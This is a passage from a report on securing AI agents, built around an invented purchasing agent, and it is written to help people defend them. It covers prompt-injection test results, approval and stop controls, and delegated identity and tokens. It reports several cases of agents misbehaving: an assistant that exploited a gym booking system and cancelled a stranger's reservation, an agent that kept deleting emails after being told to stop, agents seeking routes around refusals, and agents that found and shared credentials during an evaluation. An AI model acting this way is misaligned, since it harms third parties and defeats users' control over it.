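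Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their methods. The table shows the results with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts. "Safeguards" means probes in the coding and computer use tests, and probes plus the classifier in the browser tests.

| Setting | Scenarios and attempts | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios breached, safeguards |
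|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

A low success rate per attempt can be misleading. In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in a hundred worked, but with 200 attempts the attacker got through in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A supplier who can send the purchasing agent as many emails as he likes can likewise keep trying, at least until somebody notices. The attacker in the coding test had trained against earlier models, so one that trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

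The browser result prompted The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It is a large improvement on Opus 4.8, which, without safeguards, was breached in 31.5% of attempts on the same test. But by a common statistical rule of thumb, no breaches in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The result is also for Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards turned on, so the columns for the unprotected model are more relevant to a company that builds an agent without them. The Decoder also notes OpenAI's statement in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

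So Willison is right that these defences give no guarantee, but they can stop a large share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so they are worth having as long as nobody relies on them alone. None of the tests measures how often criminals attempt these attacks. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) offers some evidence that the threat has become less hypothetical. The 2025 edition of a report by OWASP, a software security organisation, listed plausible threats to agents, while the 2026 edition lists known vulnerabilities, vendor warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of risk.

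### Shared, unattended and orphaned agents

Even if a model always recognised its controller, somebody would still have to decide who the controller was. Díaz and colleagues want an agent that acts for a team to have a distinct identity and clear rules about what each user may do, so that one user cannot see another's data or accidentally trigger an action that affects a colleague. They also ask developers how the agent keeps each user's memory separate. An agent can save text from a malicious document as if it were a fact and act on it during a later, unrelated task. If users shared a memory, a malicious email that one buyer asked the agent to read in March could affect another buyer's order in June.

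In Google's guidance, Díaz and colleagues ask how an agent handles conflicting goals, but they do not say whose instruction should prevail when two legitimate controllers disagree. The deployer has to decide, for example by letting each buyer change only the orders that buyer started and sending other disputes to the head of purchasing.

An agent that runs overnight may have no user to identify. Díaz and colleagues ask whether the agent acts when the user may not be there to oversee it. Microsoft supports both delegated access, in which the agent acts for a user, and application-only access, in which it uses its own permissions. If an overnight agent uses application-only access, no individual's permissions limit what it can do. The best candidate for its controller is probably whoever wrote its standing instruction, such as "reorder bearings when stock falls below 2,000". Sending an email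 that starts the agent working does not make someone its controller. Any order that needs a person's approval must wait until someone is available to give it.

Google's principle is harder to apply when one agent starts another. Suppose the purchasing agent starts a second agent to compare freight quotes. The freight agent gets its task from software, so on a strict reading no human controller has instructed it. Díaz and colleagues say that arrangements with several agents need careful consideration, but they give no rule for passing authority from one agent to the next. A workable rule would be that the freight agent acts for the buyer who made the original request, with no more authority than the purchasing agent had.

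The purchasing agent should then treat the freight agent's answer as information rather than as an instruction. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) gives an example of what could happen otherwise, taken from a report by the technology company Cisco. An attacker takes over a research agent and hides instructions in its output for a financial agent, which then makes unintended trades.

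New agents also need sponsors. If an application creates an agent identity for a signed-in user and doesn't name a sponsor, Microsoft makes that user the sponsor. The user might therefore become answerable for an agent without realising the software had created one. Microsoft exempts agent administrators from this rule to avoid overburdening them. A service that creates an agent identity with no user involved must name a user or group as sponsor.

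Google's paper has no rule for what happens when a sponsor leaves the company, whereas Microsoft says that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft also lists the transfer among the tasks that an administrator can add to a workflow for employees who move or leave, so it is not entirely clear how much the administrator has to set up first. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such workflows, a departing sponsor's agents "silently transfer". The directory would still show a sponsor, but the new sponsor might not know that the agents exist.

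Expiry dates provide some protection against a sponsor who isn't paying attention. If an administrator grants an agent access with an end date, Microsoft notifies the sponsor as the date approaches, and the access ends unless the sponsor asks for an extension. A company that uses agents for important work should also appoint a second sponsor and require any new sponsor to confirm that the agent is still needed.

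### Roles for the purchasing agent

At the invented manufacturer, each of the four buyers is the controller for the requests they type. While working on a buyer's request, the agent should have no more access than that buyer has. For overnight reorders, the controller is the buyer who wrote the standing instruction, and the agent uses its own, narrower permissions. The head of purchasing is the sponsor, her deputy is the second sponsor, and an IT administrator is the owner. These appointments establish who answers for the agent inside the company, but not who is legally liable.

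Suppliers are not controllers. A supplier's email may provide information, such as a delivery date or a stock shortage, for a task that a buyer has already started. It may also lead the agent to ask the buyer a question. The agent may not act on a supplier's email to start an order, increase a quantity, change where a payment goes, disclose another supplier's prices or add a standing instruction to its memory.

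Some emails will be hard to classify. "Our minimum order is now 5,000 units" is a fact about the supplier's terms, but it could also lead the agent to buy five times as many bearings as the buyer wanted. A dishonest supplier could write that sentence without hiding any instructions in the email. The harmful actions in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied also resembled the agent's ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

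The company therefore needs a rule that does not depend on whether a sentence counts as an instruction. If an email would change anything the buyer has decided, the agent should ask the buyer. The model will sometimes fail to ask, so the ordering system should also reject any order that goes beyond what a buyer requested.

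## Human approval and the ability to stop an agent

Asking a buyer to confirm every unusual order protects the company only if the buyer reads the request before clicking. In two experiments from 2026, people approved between 40% and 86% of the harmful or unrequested actions they could have refused. Some vendors have responded by asking people less often and letting software block more actions. The deployer then has to decide which actions still need a person's approval and make sure someone can stop the agent when an approval turns out to be a mistake.

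### Four ways to intervene

A person can check an agent's work at four points. With *approval before an action*, the harness holds a tool call until someone approves or rejects it. With *approval of a plan*, the agent lists its intended steps, and someone accepts or changes the list before the agent takes any of them. *Review afterwards* means reading the record of what the agent did and correcting any mistakes. *Interruption* means halting the agent while it works.

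Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers restricted agents in advance, planned the work with them, watched them in real time and reviewed the results. Earlier research had described oversight mostly as a reaction to what an agent had already done, but these developers also worked to prevent mistakes.

| Form | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
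|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | One harmful step, such as an order to the wrong supplier | Harm that builds up over several ordinary-looking steps |
| Approval of a plan | A misunderstood request or a poor approach | Steps the agent adds later, including any that an attacker induces |
| Review afterwards | Mistakes visible in the result, and patterns across many actions | Irreversible actions, which the reviewer finds too late |
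| Interruption | A long task that goes wrong while someone is watching | Actions that finish in seconds, and anything the agent does unattended |

Suppose a buyer asks for a thousand bearings and the agent plans to order ten thousand. The buyer can catch this error in the plan. If the plan is correct but a supplier's email later leads the agent to raise the quantity, the buyer can catch the change only by checking the order itself. Because late review has limits, Shavit and colleagues propose that actions people can check only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

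A user's ability to interrupt an agent also depends on how long it works at a stretch. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by Anthropic, which found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The longest stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Users may not understand what is happening before a short stretch ends, and few will watch closely throughout a long one.

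### Which actions need approval

Vendors and researchers mostly sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person.

Spending money is an obvious reason for an agent to ask for approval. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a large, irreversible financial transaction may be too important to delegate, and Google's $100 and $500 purchase thresholds apply the same idea to smaller sums. But the amount is only a rough guide to the harm, since the manufacturer can probably cancel a large order the same afternoon but cannot recall an email that disclosed its negotiated prices.

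According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and edit files inside the project without approval. Edits don't need approval because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Other actions go to an automated check with more than twenty default rules for what to block. The rules cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and interfering with other people's work.

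The security rules cover turning off logging and changing the agent's own permissions. An administrator can quickly reverse either change, but the log will have a gap, and the agent may already have used its extra permissions. A deployer should therefore treat changes to security settings as high-risk even when they are easy to reverse.

The risk of an action can also depend on where the agent takes it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which, by default, an agent can change files in the user's own workspace but needs approval for state-changing actions elsewhere. The agent needs approval every time it submits a workflow (a batch of computing jobs), even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

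The purchasing agent could search contracts and draft orders without approval. It would need a buyer's consent to place an order or email a new address. It should be unable to change its own spending limit, even with a buyer's consent, because a buyer in a hurry might agree to it.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the manufacturer instead asks for confirmation of every operation, including contract searches, and one buyer receives 200 requests a day. At 10 seconds each, the requests take about 33 minutes a day. That is tolerable, but 10 seconds is not long to compare an order with a contract.

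The number of harmful actions that get through is the number proposed multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. If two of the 200 daily requests are harmful, the buyer sees ten in a working week. A buyer who catches 90% of them lets one through. At a catch rate of 60%, four get through, and at 14%, between eight and nine. The two lower rates are close to those in the experiments described below.

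Asking less often gives the buyer more time for each decision. With 20 requests a day instead of 200, the buyer could spend 100 seconds on each in the same 33 minutes. This helps only if the harmful actions are among the 20 that reach the buyer, so the company still depends on the rule or software that filters out the other 180.

### How carefully people review

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most requests are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

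Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if repeated requests wear people down.

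The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not what the study measured. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which also lets its agents work longer without interruption. For these reasons, the 13.6% is weak evidence of how a buyer would treat the company's money, although they do less to explain the decline over a session.

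In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an independent experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 actions, or about eight seconds each.

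Yan's participants had some advantages over Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions instead of computer commands, and they had more reason to stay alert because more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach. But some of the overreach was fairly harmless. Of the participants who reviewed each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The two catch rates therefore measure different things, and neither applies directly to another workplace.

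Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach when the agent asked. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so a deployer cannot judge an approval system by asking its users whether they feel in control.

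Human approval sometimes fails because the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. Some reports fell into both groups. A user who approves a routine-looking command to run a script, for example, also approves whatever the script contains. Similarly, a buyer can't properly assess a purchase request that shows an order number but not the supplier, quantity and price.

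Technical expertise does not ensure that people review an agent's actions closely before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline more than trust in the agent.

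Reviewing finished work can also fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or subtly wrong. Participants who missed the subtle defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A buyer who looks over a week of orders may likewise notice a missing delivery sooner than a price 4% above the contract.

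Many users stop approving individual actions. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users switch from approving each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

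That interpretation is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The survey of 203 developers also found that they stepped in mostly to correct misunderstood tasks and less often to stop risky actions. People seem to be better at telling an agent what they want than at guarding against a rare harmful step.

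### Plans, automated screening and questions

Anthropic introduced Plan Mode, a feature of Claude Code, for tasks that would otherwise need dozens of approvals. Claude presents its whole plan, which the user can edit or approve before anything happens, and the user can still intervene later. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single-action requests. This suggests that they read plans more attentively, but they may also reject a plan because it is inefficient or incomplete, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

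A plan also goes out of date as the agent works. The agent filing travel receipts could not have known it would need the expense policy until the system rejected the hotel bill. A deployer can therefore treat the approved plan as a limit and require new approval for any consequential step outside it. For the purchasing agent, the supplier, quantity and maximum price would be enough to define that limit.

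Anthropic's second response, auto mode, replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a model that judges each proposed action. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot sway it with a persuasive explanation. Its instructions distinguish questions from commands, so a user who asks "can we fix this?" has not given the agent permission to make the fix.

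The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people, but an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate it would wrongly stop the purchasing agent less than once a day, but these figures all come from programming, and nobody has shown that they hold for purchasing.

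Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier helped.

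The effect of screening also depends on what happens to the flagged actions. In one group of Yan's experiment, a model screened the actions first and sent all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. If the software can identify an action that the agent should never take, it should block the action without asking. Auto mode blocks the agent from sending code or secrets to outside services in this way, and the user can allow such a transfer only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

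Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse than carefully reviewing every action, and recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company could combine software checks with human review by letting software block the worst actions and allow the harmless ones, and giving a buyer enough time to read the few that remain.

The third response is to train the agent to ask when it is uncertain, and Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks. But according to The Decoder, Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Most of the check-ins therefore help with the quality of the work, and the doubling doesn't measure how often Claude catches a harmful step.

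An agent may also fail to ask for approval when it has the relevant information. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where a fact on one page made the requested action harmful. Agents often reached that page, generated text that identified the harm, and carried out the action anyway. When the fact was instead in an email away from the agent's route, two configurations opened the email in 0% and 6% of runs and took the harmful action in more than 90%. This is another reason to keep a fixed list of actions that require approval, since an agent can't ask about a problem it doesn't know about.

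### How to stop an agent

Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A typed "stop" is one more piece of text for the model to process, and the model may not act on it. A reliable stop control has to work through the software around the model, in roughly this order:

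1. Revoke the agent's credentials, starting with those for money and outside communication, so that it can no longer act even if it is still running.
2. End the process that runs the agent, and cancel any scheduled restart or queued action.
3. Stop every other agent it started, along with any agents those have started.
4. Find out which tasks are half-finished, then complete or reverse them.

Shavit and colleagues want the user to be able to stop either one category of an agent's actions or the whole agent at any time. For example, an administrator could withdraw the purchasing agent's access to the ordering system while it continues to answer questions about contracts. They also say the agent should not be able to block or tamper with a shutdown, and that the original user should be able to stop any other agents it has started. If the purchasing agent has started a second agent to compare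 freight quotes, stopping only the first would leave the second running, possibly with its own access.

Stopping an agent is hardest when its work is half finished. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people, and someone shuts it down after it has sent two invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that the other three have not heard about. Shavit and colleagues propose that the agent prepare a fallback before it begins, such as a script that tells anyone already invited that the meeting may not happen.

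This solution conflicts with the first step above if the script uses the agent's own email access, because revoking that access also prevents the script from sending the apology. The deployer could give the fallback a separate account that can send only a fixed message to people the agent has already contacted. For the purchasing agent, it may be simpler to keep a list of open orders outside the agent and have a buyer call the suppliers. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complex, and that some might need their own agent.

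Someone also has to notice that the agent needs stopping. For unattended work, Shavit and colleagues suggest a time-out, after which the agent pauses until a person reviews and reauthorises it. They also suggest shutting the agent down automatically when a warning sign passes a threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. The manufacturer could suspend overnight ordering if the agent placed more orders in an hour than it normally places in a day.

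Current products provide some of these controls. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, let users take control of the browser. In Microsoft's system, administrators and sponsors can disable an agent's identity. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and returns the decision to the user. If no user is present, the software ends the process. The limit matters because agents often look for another route after a refusal, and some of those routes may be as harmful as the first.

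Anthropic's descriptions of auto mode do not include a procedure for repairing work the agent has already begun. The classifier checks a task when Claude hands it to another agent, and reviews that agent's actions when it returns the result. These checks can catch a bad handover, but they are not a single control that stops all the agents.

### The gym-booking case

The Australian gym booking from August 2026 is a useful test of these controls because the harm took only a few steps. The user, whom press reports call Andrew, was running the open-source agent software OpenClaw on Anthropic's Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, he asked whether he could move up from fourth place on the waiting list for another class after the assistant had told him about the bookings beyond the gym's limit.

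The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew from fourth to third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, which draws on ABC's report. The assistant could not undo the cancellation, so the other person would have to rejoin the list, presumably at the end.

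Nobody could have interrupted the assistant in time, because a single cancellation finishes before anyone can press a button. Reviewing its actions afterwards revealed the problem, but too late to restore the place. An earlier review could have helped, because the bookings beyond the permitted date were a warning that the assistant was ignoring the gym's rules. Andrew could still have cancelled those bookings and restricted its access before he asked about the waiting list.

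Plan approval would probably have worked well. Andrew had asked whether something was possible, so an assistant limited to planning would have replied with a proposal. Auto mode's rule about questions supports the same response, and another of its rules covers changes to things the agent did not create. But these rules are part of Claude Code, and the classifier that applies them sometimes misses such cases.

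Approval before the action would have helped only if the approval request stated the action's effect. Most people would hesitate to approve "Cancel another member's place on the waiting list", but they might approve a technical command containing a reservation number. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may affect other users. It also advises online services to authenticate their users properly. If the gym's system had allowed only the member who made a booking to cancel it, the cancellation would have failed whatever the assistant or Andrew decided.

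Human approval is also weak here because Andrew stood to gain from the cancellation, while the member who stood to lose had no say. A better prompt would not fix this. IBTimes UK found no indication that anyone told the other member what had happened. When an action takes something from a person outside the conversation, the user's consent is not enough to justify it, and the harness should block the action instead of asking the user for approval.

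## Agent identity and delegated permission

The gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. A company's systems may run that check properly and still misidentify who is acting if an agent signs in with an employee's password, because they record everything the agent does as the employee's work. Giving the agent its own identity fixes this and lets a service check both the agent's permissions and the user's before it opens a contract or accepts an order.

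### Borrowed logins and shared keys

Suppose the manufacturer quickly sets up its purchasing agent by giving it a buyer's username and password. The next morning, the log shows that the buyer opened 40 contracts overnight. According to the FedScoop opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, such a log cannot show whether the employee acted, an agent acted on the employee's behalf, or the agent completed its task in an unexpected way.

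The company can't limit the agent separately either. If it stops the account from placing orders, the buyer can't place orders. If the agent misbehaves, the company has to lock the buyer out to stop it.

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service. If three agents share one key, their requests appear to come from a single caller, and cancelling the key stops all three. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, adds that a static key doesn't prove identity, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. These keys also give broad access to a service, with no way to set narrower limits for one agent.

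NIST found that people commonly give agents their personal and work passwords, mostly for convenience. Running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account is also convenient, but the agent can then do whatever the account can do, and its keys are often stored unprotected in local files. NIST accepts that people will keep running agents locally, and recommends a hardened harness or a sandbox, which is a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can run commands without reaching everything else.

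Websites that serve the public have a harder problem, because they don't control their visitors' agents. If a customer gives an agent their password, the website may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

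### What an agent identity is

An agent identity is an account or cryptographic identifier that belongs to one agent and distinguishes it from its users and from other agents. It is easy to confuse with three other things:

- The model's name identifies the software that does the reasoning. The manufacturer could run its purchasing agent and a customer service agent on the same model, and each would need its own identity.
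- The user's identity belongs to the person the agent is working for, who may change several times a day. The purchasing agent keeps one identity while it serves four buyers.
- A credential is the proof of identity that the agent presents, such as a certificate. The company can replace a stolen credential and keep the identity, much as a bank replaces a lost card without closing the account.

An agent keeps the same identity when its model changes, so a company can give it a more capable model or a new tool and leave its permissions unchanged. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, calls this "identity drift" (Biometric Update, *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*). A company should therefore review an agent's permissions when it changes the model or tools, even if nobody has asked for more access.

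Kantara also points out that an agent may exist for only a few seconds and that anyone running it can make many copies. If ten copies of the purchasing agent work at once under one identity, the log still can't show which copy placed an order. Giving each run its own number would solve this without ten entries in the directory.

### The overlap between the agent's and the user's permissions

An agent that reorders bearings overnight acts in its own right, so only its own permissions limit it. When a buyer types a request, the agent acts for that buyer, using delegated permission. The company then has to consider both the agent's permissions and the buyer's, because relying on either alone can lead to mistakes.

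Suppose the contract system checks only the agent's permissions. A junior buyer who isn't allowed to open contracts asks, "What do we pay our usual supplier for bearings?" The agent is allowed to read every contract, so the system opens the file and the agent replies with the negotiated price. This is the confused deputy problem that David C described. It can happen without hidden instructions, and the junior buyer may not realise that the contract was restricted.

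If the system checks only the user's permissions, an agent working for a senior buyer can do everything the buyer can, including tasks that nobody intended for an agent. FedScoop gives the example of an acquisition specialist who can use several document stores. An agent that summarises documents from one of those stores may need only read access to a single dataset.

The company can avoid both mistakes by requiring both permissions for every delegated action:

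**permissions for the request = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions**

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. An action is in the overlap only if the agent and the user are each allowed to do it. The table applies the rule to the purchasing agent.

| Action | Agent | Senior buyer | Junior buyer | Agent acting for senior buyer | Agent acting for junior buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
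| Read the bearings contract | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Place an order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The junior buyer can no longer obtain the contract through the agent. The senior buyer can still change a supplier's bank details, but only in person, so a fraudulent email that fools the agent can't redirect a payment.

The rule tests each document separately, but an agent can take several documents that a user may read and combine them into an answer that the user should not have. For example, a junior buyer who can see order totals and delivery quantities could have the agent work out the contract price from them. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should judge the sensitivity of such combined data and whether the user is authorised to receive the result, neither of which can be settled by checking permissions file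 by file.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may also serve more than one person in a single task. If two buyers work on an order together and the agent pools their permissions, each may receive the other's documents. It would be safer to use each buyer's permissions only for that buyer's requests, and to post an answer in a shared conversation only if everyone there is allowed to read it.

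An agent that can take only the actions permitted to both it and its user is still vulnerable to prompt injection. Instructions in a supplier's email, for example, can make an agent working for a senior buyer read contracts and place orders, because both the agent and the buyer are allowed to do those things. This restriction limits the damage, and narrowing the agent's permissions to the current task would limit it further.

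### A delegated request, step by step

Most systems delegate access using OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. The program receives an access token, a short piece of signed data that it presents with each request. An authorisation server, usually part of the company's login system, issues the tokens.

OAuth works best if the authorisation server can also identify the program requesting access. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is one way to do this. Software in the company's infrastructure inspects a running program, confirms what it is and where it is running, and issues it a cryptographic identity. The program can then prove its identity without a developer having to put a password in a file. A company can use SPIFFE to verify that the caller is the purchasing agent and OAuth to determine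 what the agent may do and for whom.

Suppose a senior buyer asks the purchasing agent to look up the agreed price of bearings. A typical system would handle the request like this:

1. The buyer signs in on the company's login page, which shows that the agent wants to read contracts and create orders, and the buyer consents. If an administrator has already consented for the whole department, the buyer doesn't see the question.
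2. The authorisation server issues a token that connects the agent's session to this buyer. The agent never receives the buyer's password.
3. That token works only at the agent's own service. To open the contract, the harness sends it back to the authorisation server with proof of the agent's identity, and asks for a token for the contract system. This is called token exchange.
4. The server checks that the buyer and the agent are both entitled to make the request, then issues a new token limited to reading contracts for the next ten minutes.
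5. The harness presents the new token to the contract system, which checks it and opens the bearings contract.
6. The contract system records that the purchasing agent, acting for this buyer, read the bearings contract at 10:42.

The harness holds the tokens throughout. The model doesn't need to see them, and it cannot be tricked into revealing a token it has never received.

The token from step 4 contains the information that the contract system needs for its check:

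| Field | Value in this example | Use at the contract system |
|---|---|---|
| User | The senior buyer | Look up what the buyer may read |
| Acting party | The purchasing agent | Look up what the agent may read |
| Intended service | The contract system | Reject tokens for any other service |
| Scope | Read contracts | Refuse any attempt to change a contract |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Refuse the token from then on |

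The scope in this token covers reading contracts in general, but it doesn't establish that this buyer may open this contract, so the contract system still has to check. If a developer treats the scope as sufficient, the confused deputy problem returns, even though the token is valid and the log entry looks normal.

The "acting party" field is also easy to omit. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2020 token exchange standard allows both delegation, where the token names the user and the agent, and impersonation, where it names only the user. With impersonation, the contract system can't tell the agent from the user, just as with a borrowed login. Deployers should ask which kind of token a product issues before choosing it.

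A token's expiry time affects how quickly a company can stop an agent. Many services verify a token's signature without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast, but they will accept the token until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the agent. The purchasing agent could therefore keep working for up to ten minutes after someone disables its identity if it uses ten-minute tokens, or up to 90 days if it uses 90-day tokens. The ordering system can avoid this delay by checking with the authorisation server before it accepts each order.

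### The rules in the Model Context Protocol

According to Booth and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard for connecting models to tools, uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation and follows the draft of a newer version, OAuth 2.1. The November 2025 version of the MCP specification makes authorisation optional. A tool server that uses it must reject any token intended for another service and must not pass the agent's token to another service. Without those rules, a contract search tool could try the purchasing agent's token on the ordering system.

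Under the specification, developers of tools that run on the user's own computer should instead take credentials from the local environment. In practice, these can be static keys in local files, which NIST warns about. Shostack's complaint that MCP lacked strong authentication and authorisation therefore has less force now for remote tools, but a deployer still can't assume that a tool is safe just because it uses MCP.

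MCP also has a feature, called elicitation, for asking the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that someone could use it to ask for a password, and the agent could then impersonate the user. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way. For the purchasing agent, the company could tell its buyers that a legitimate password request will never appear in the agent's chat window.

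### Stolen tokens and the Salesloft Drift theft

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, including thieves. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot from the software company Salesloft that many customers had connected to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers copied data from those accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for further passwords and keys. Google said more than 700 organisations might be affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

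The customers had authorised Drift, and Drift held tokens that could renew its access without anyone signing in again. The attackers' requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an approved application, so they didn't have to fool Drift's AI model or find a flaw in Salesforce. The case is evidence about connected software in general and provides little evidence about how AI agents behave, but an agent with tokens for a mailbox, a contract store and an ordering system would be at least as attractive a target.

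Short expiry times would have helped only partly. A thief who copies a ten-minute token has at most ten minutes to use it, but one who also steals the means of renewing it can continue until somebody notices. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) addresses token theft more directly by tying a token to a secret key that stays with the legitimate program, so a copied token is useless without the key. NIST says DPoP can mitigate many cases of token theft. Narrow scopes also help, because even a thief with a working token and its key can get only the records the token covers.

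In its August post, NIST blamed static and long-lived tokens for many substantial security incidents, but gave no count. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. FedScoop says they emphasise token verification, control over a token's whole lifetime and continuous monitoring.

Agents can also find credentials that nobody meant to give them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Biometric Update, citing an investigation by the research organisation METR, reports that the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. A purchasing agent is much less likely to look for passwords than these agents, which were working on cybersecurity tasks. NIST nevertheless warns that agents in general may use abandoned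 credentials to gain more access, even when their own authorisation is strictly limited. A company that gives its agent a restricted identity should therefore also search the shared drive for old passwords that the agent could read.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID and a Google equivalent

A company with hundreds of agents can manage these identities with a tool such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. An administrator or developer starts with a blueprint, which Microsoft describes as a reusable template with preconfigured permissions, policies and settings, and the company then creates individual agent identities from it. If the manufacturer opened a second factory, it could use the same blueprint to create a purchasing agent there, with its own identity and sponsor. Blueprints save work and keep agents consistent, but every agent made from a blueprint also gets any overly broad permission it contains.

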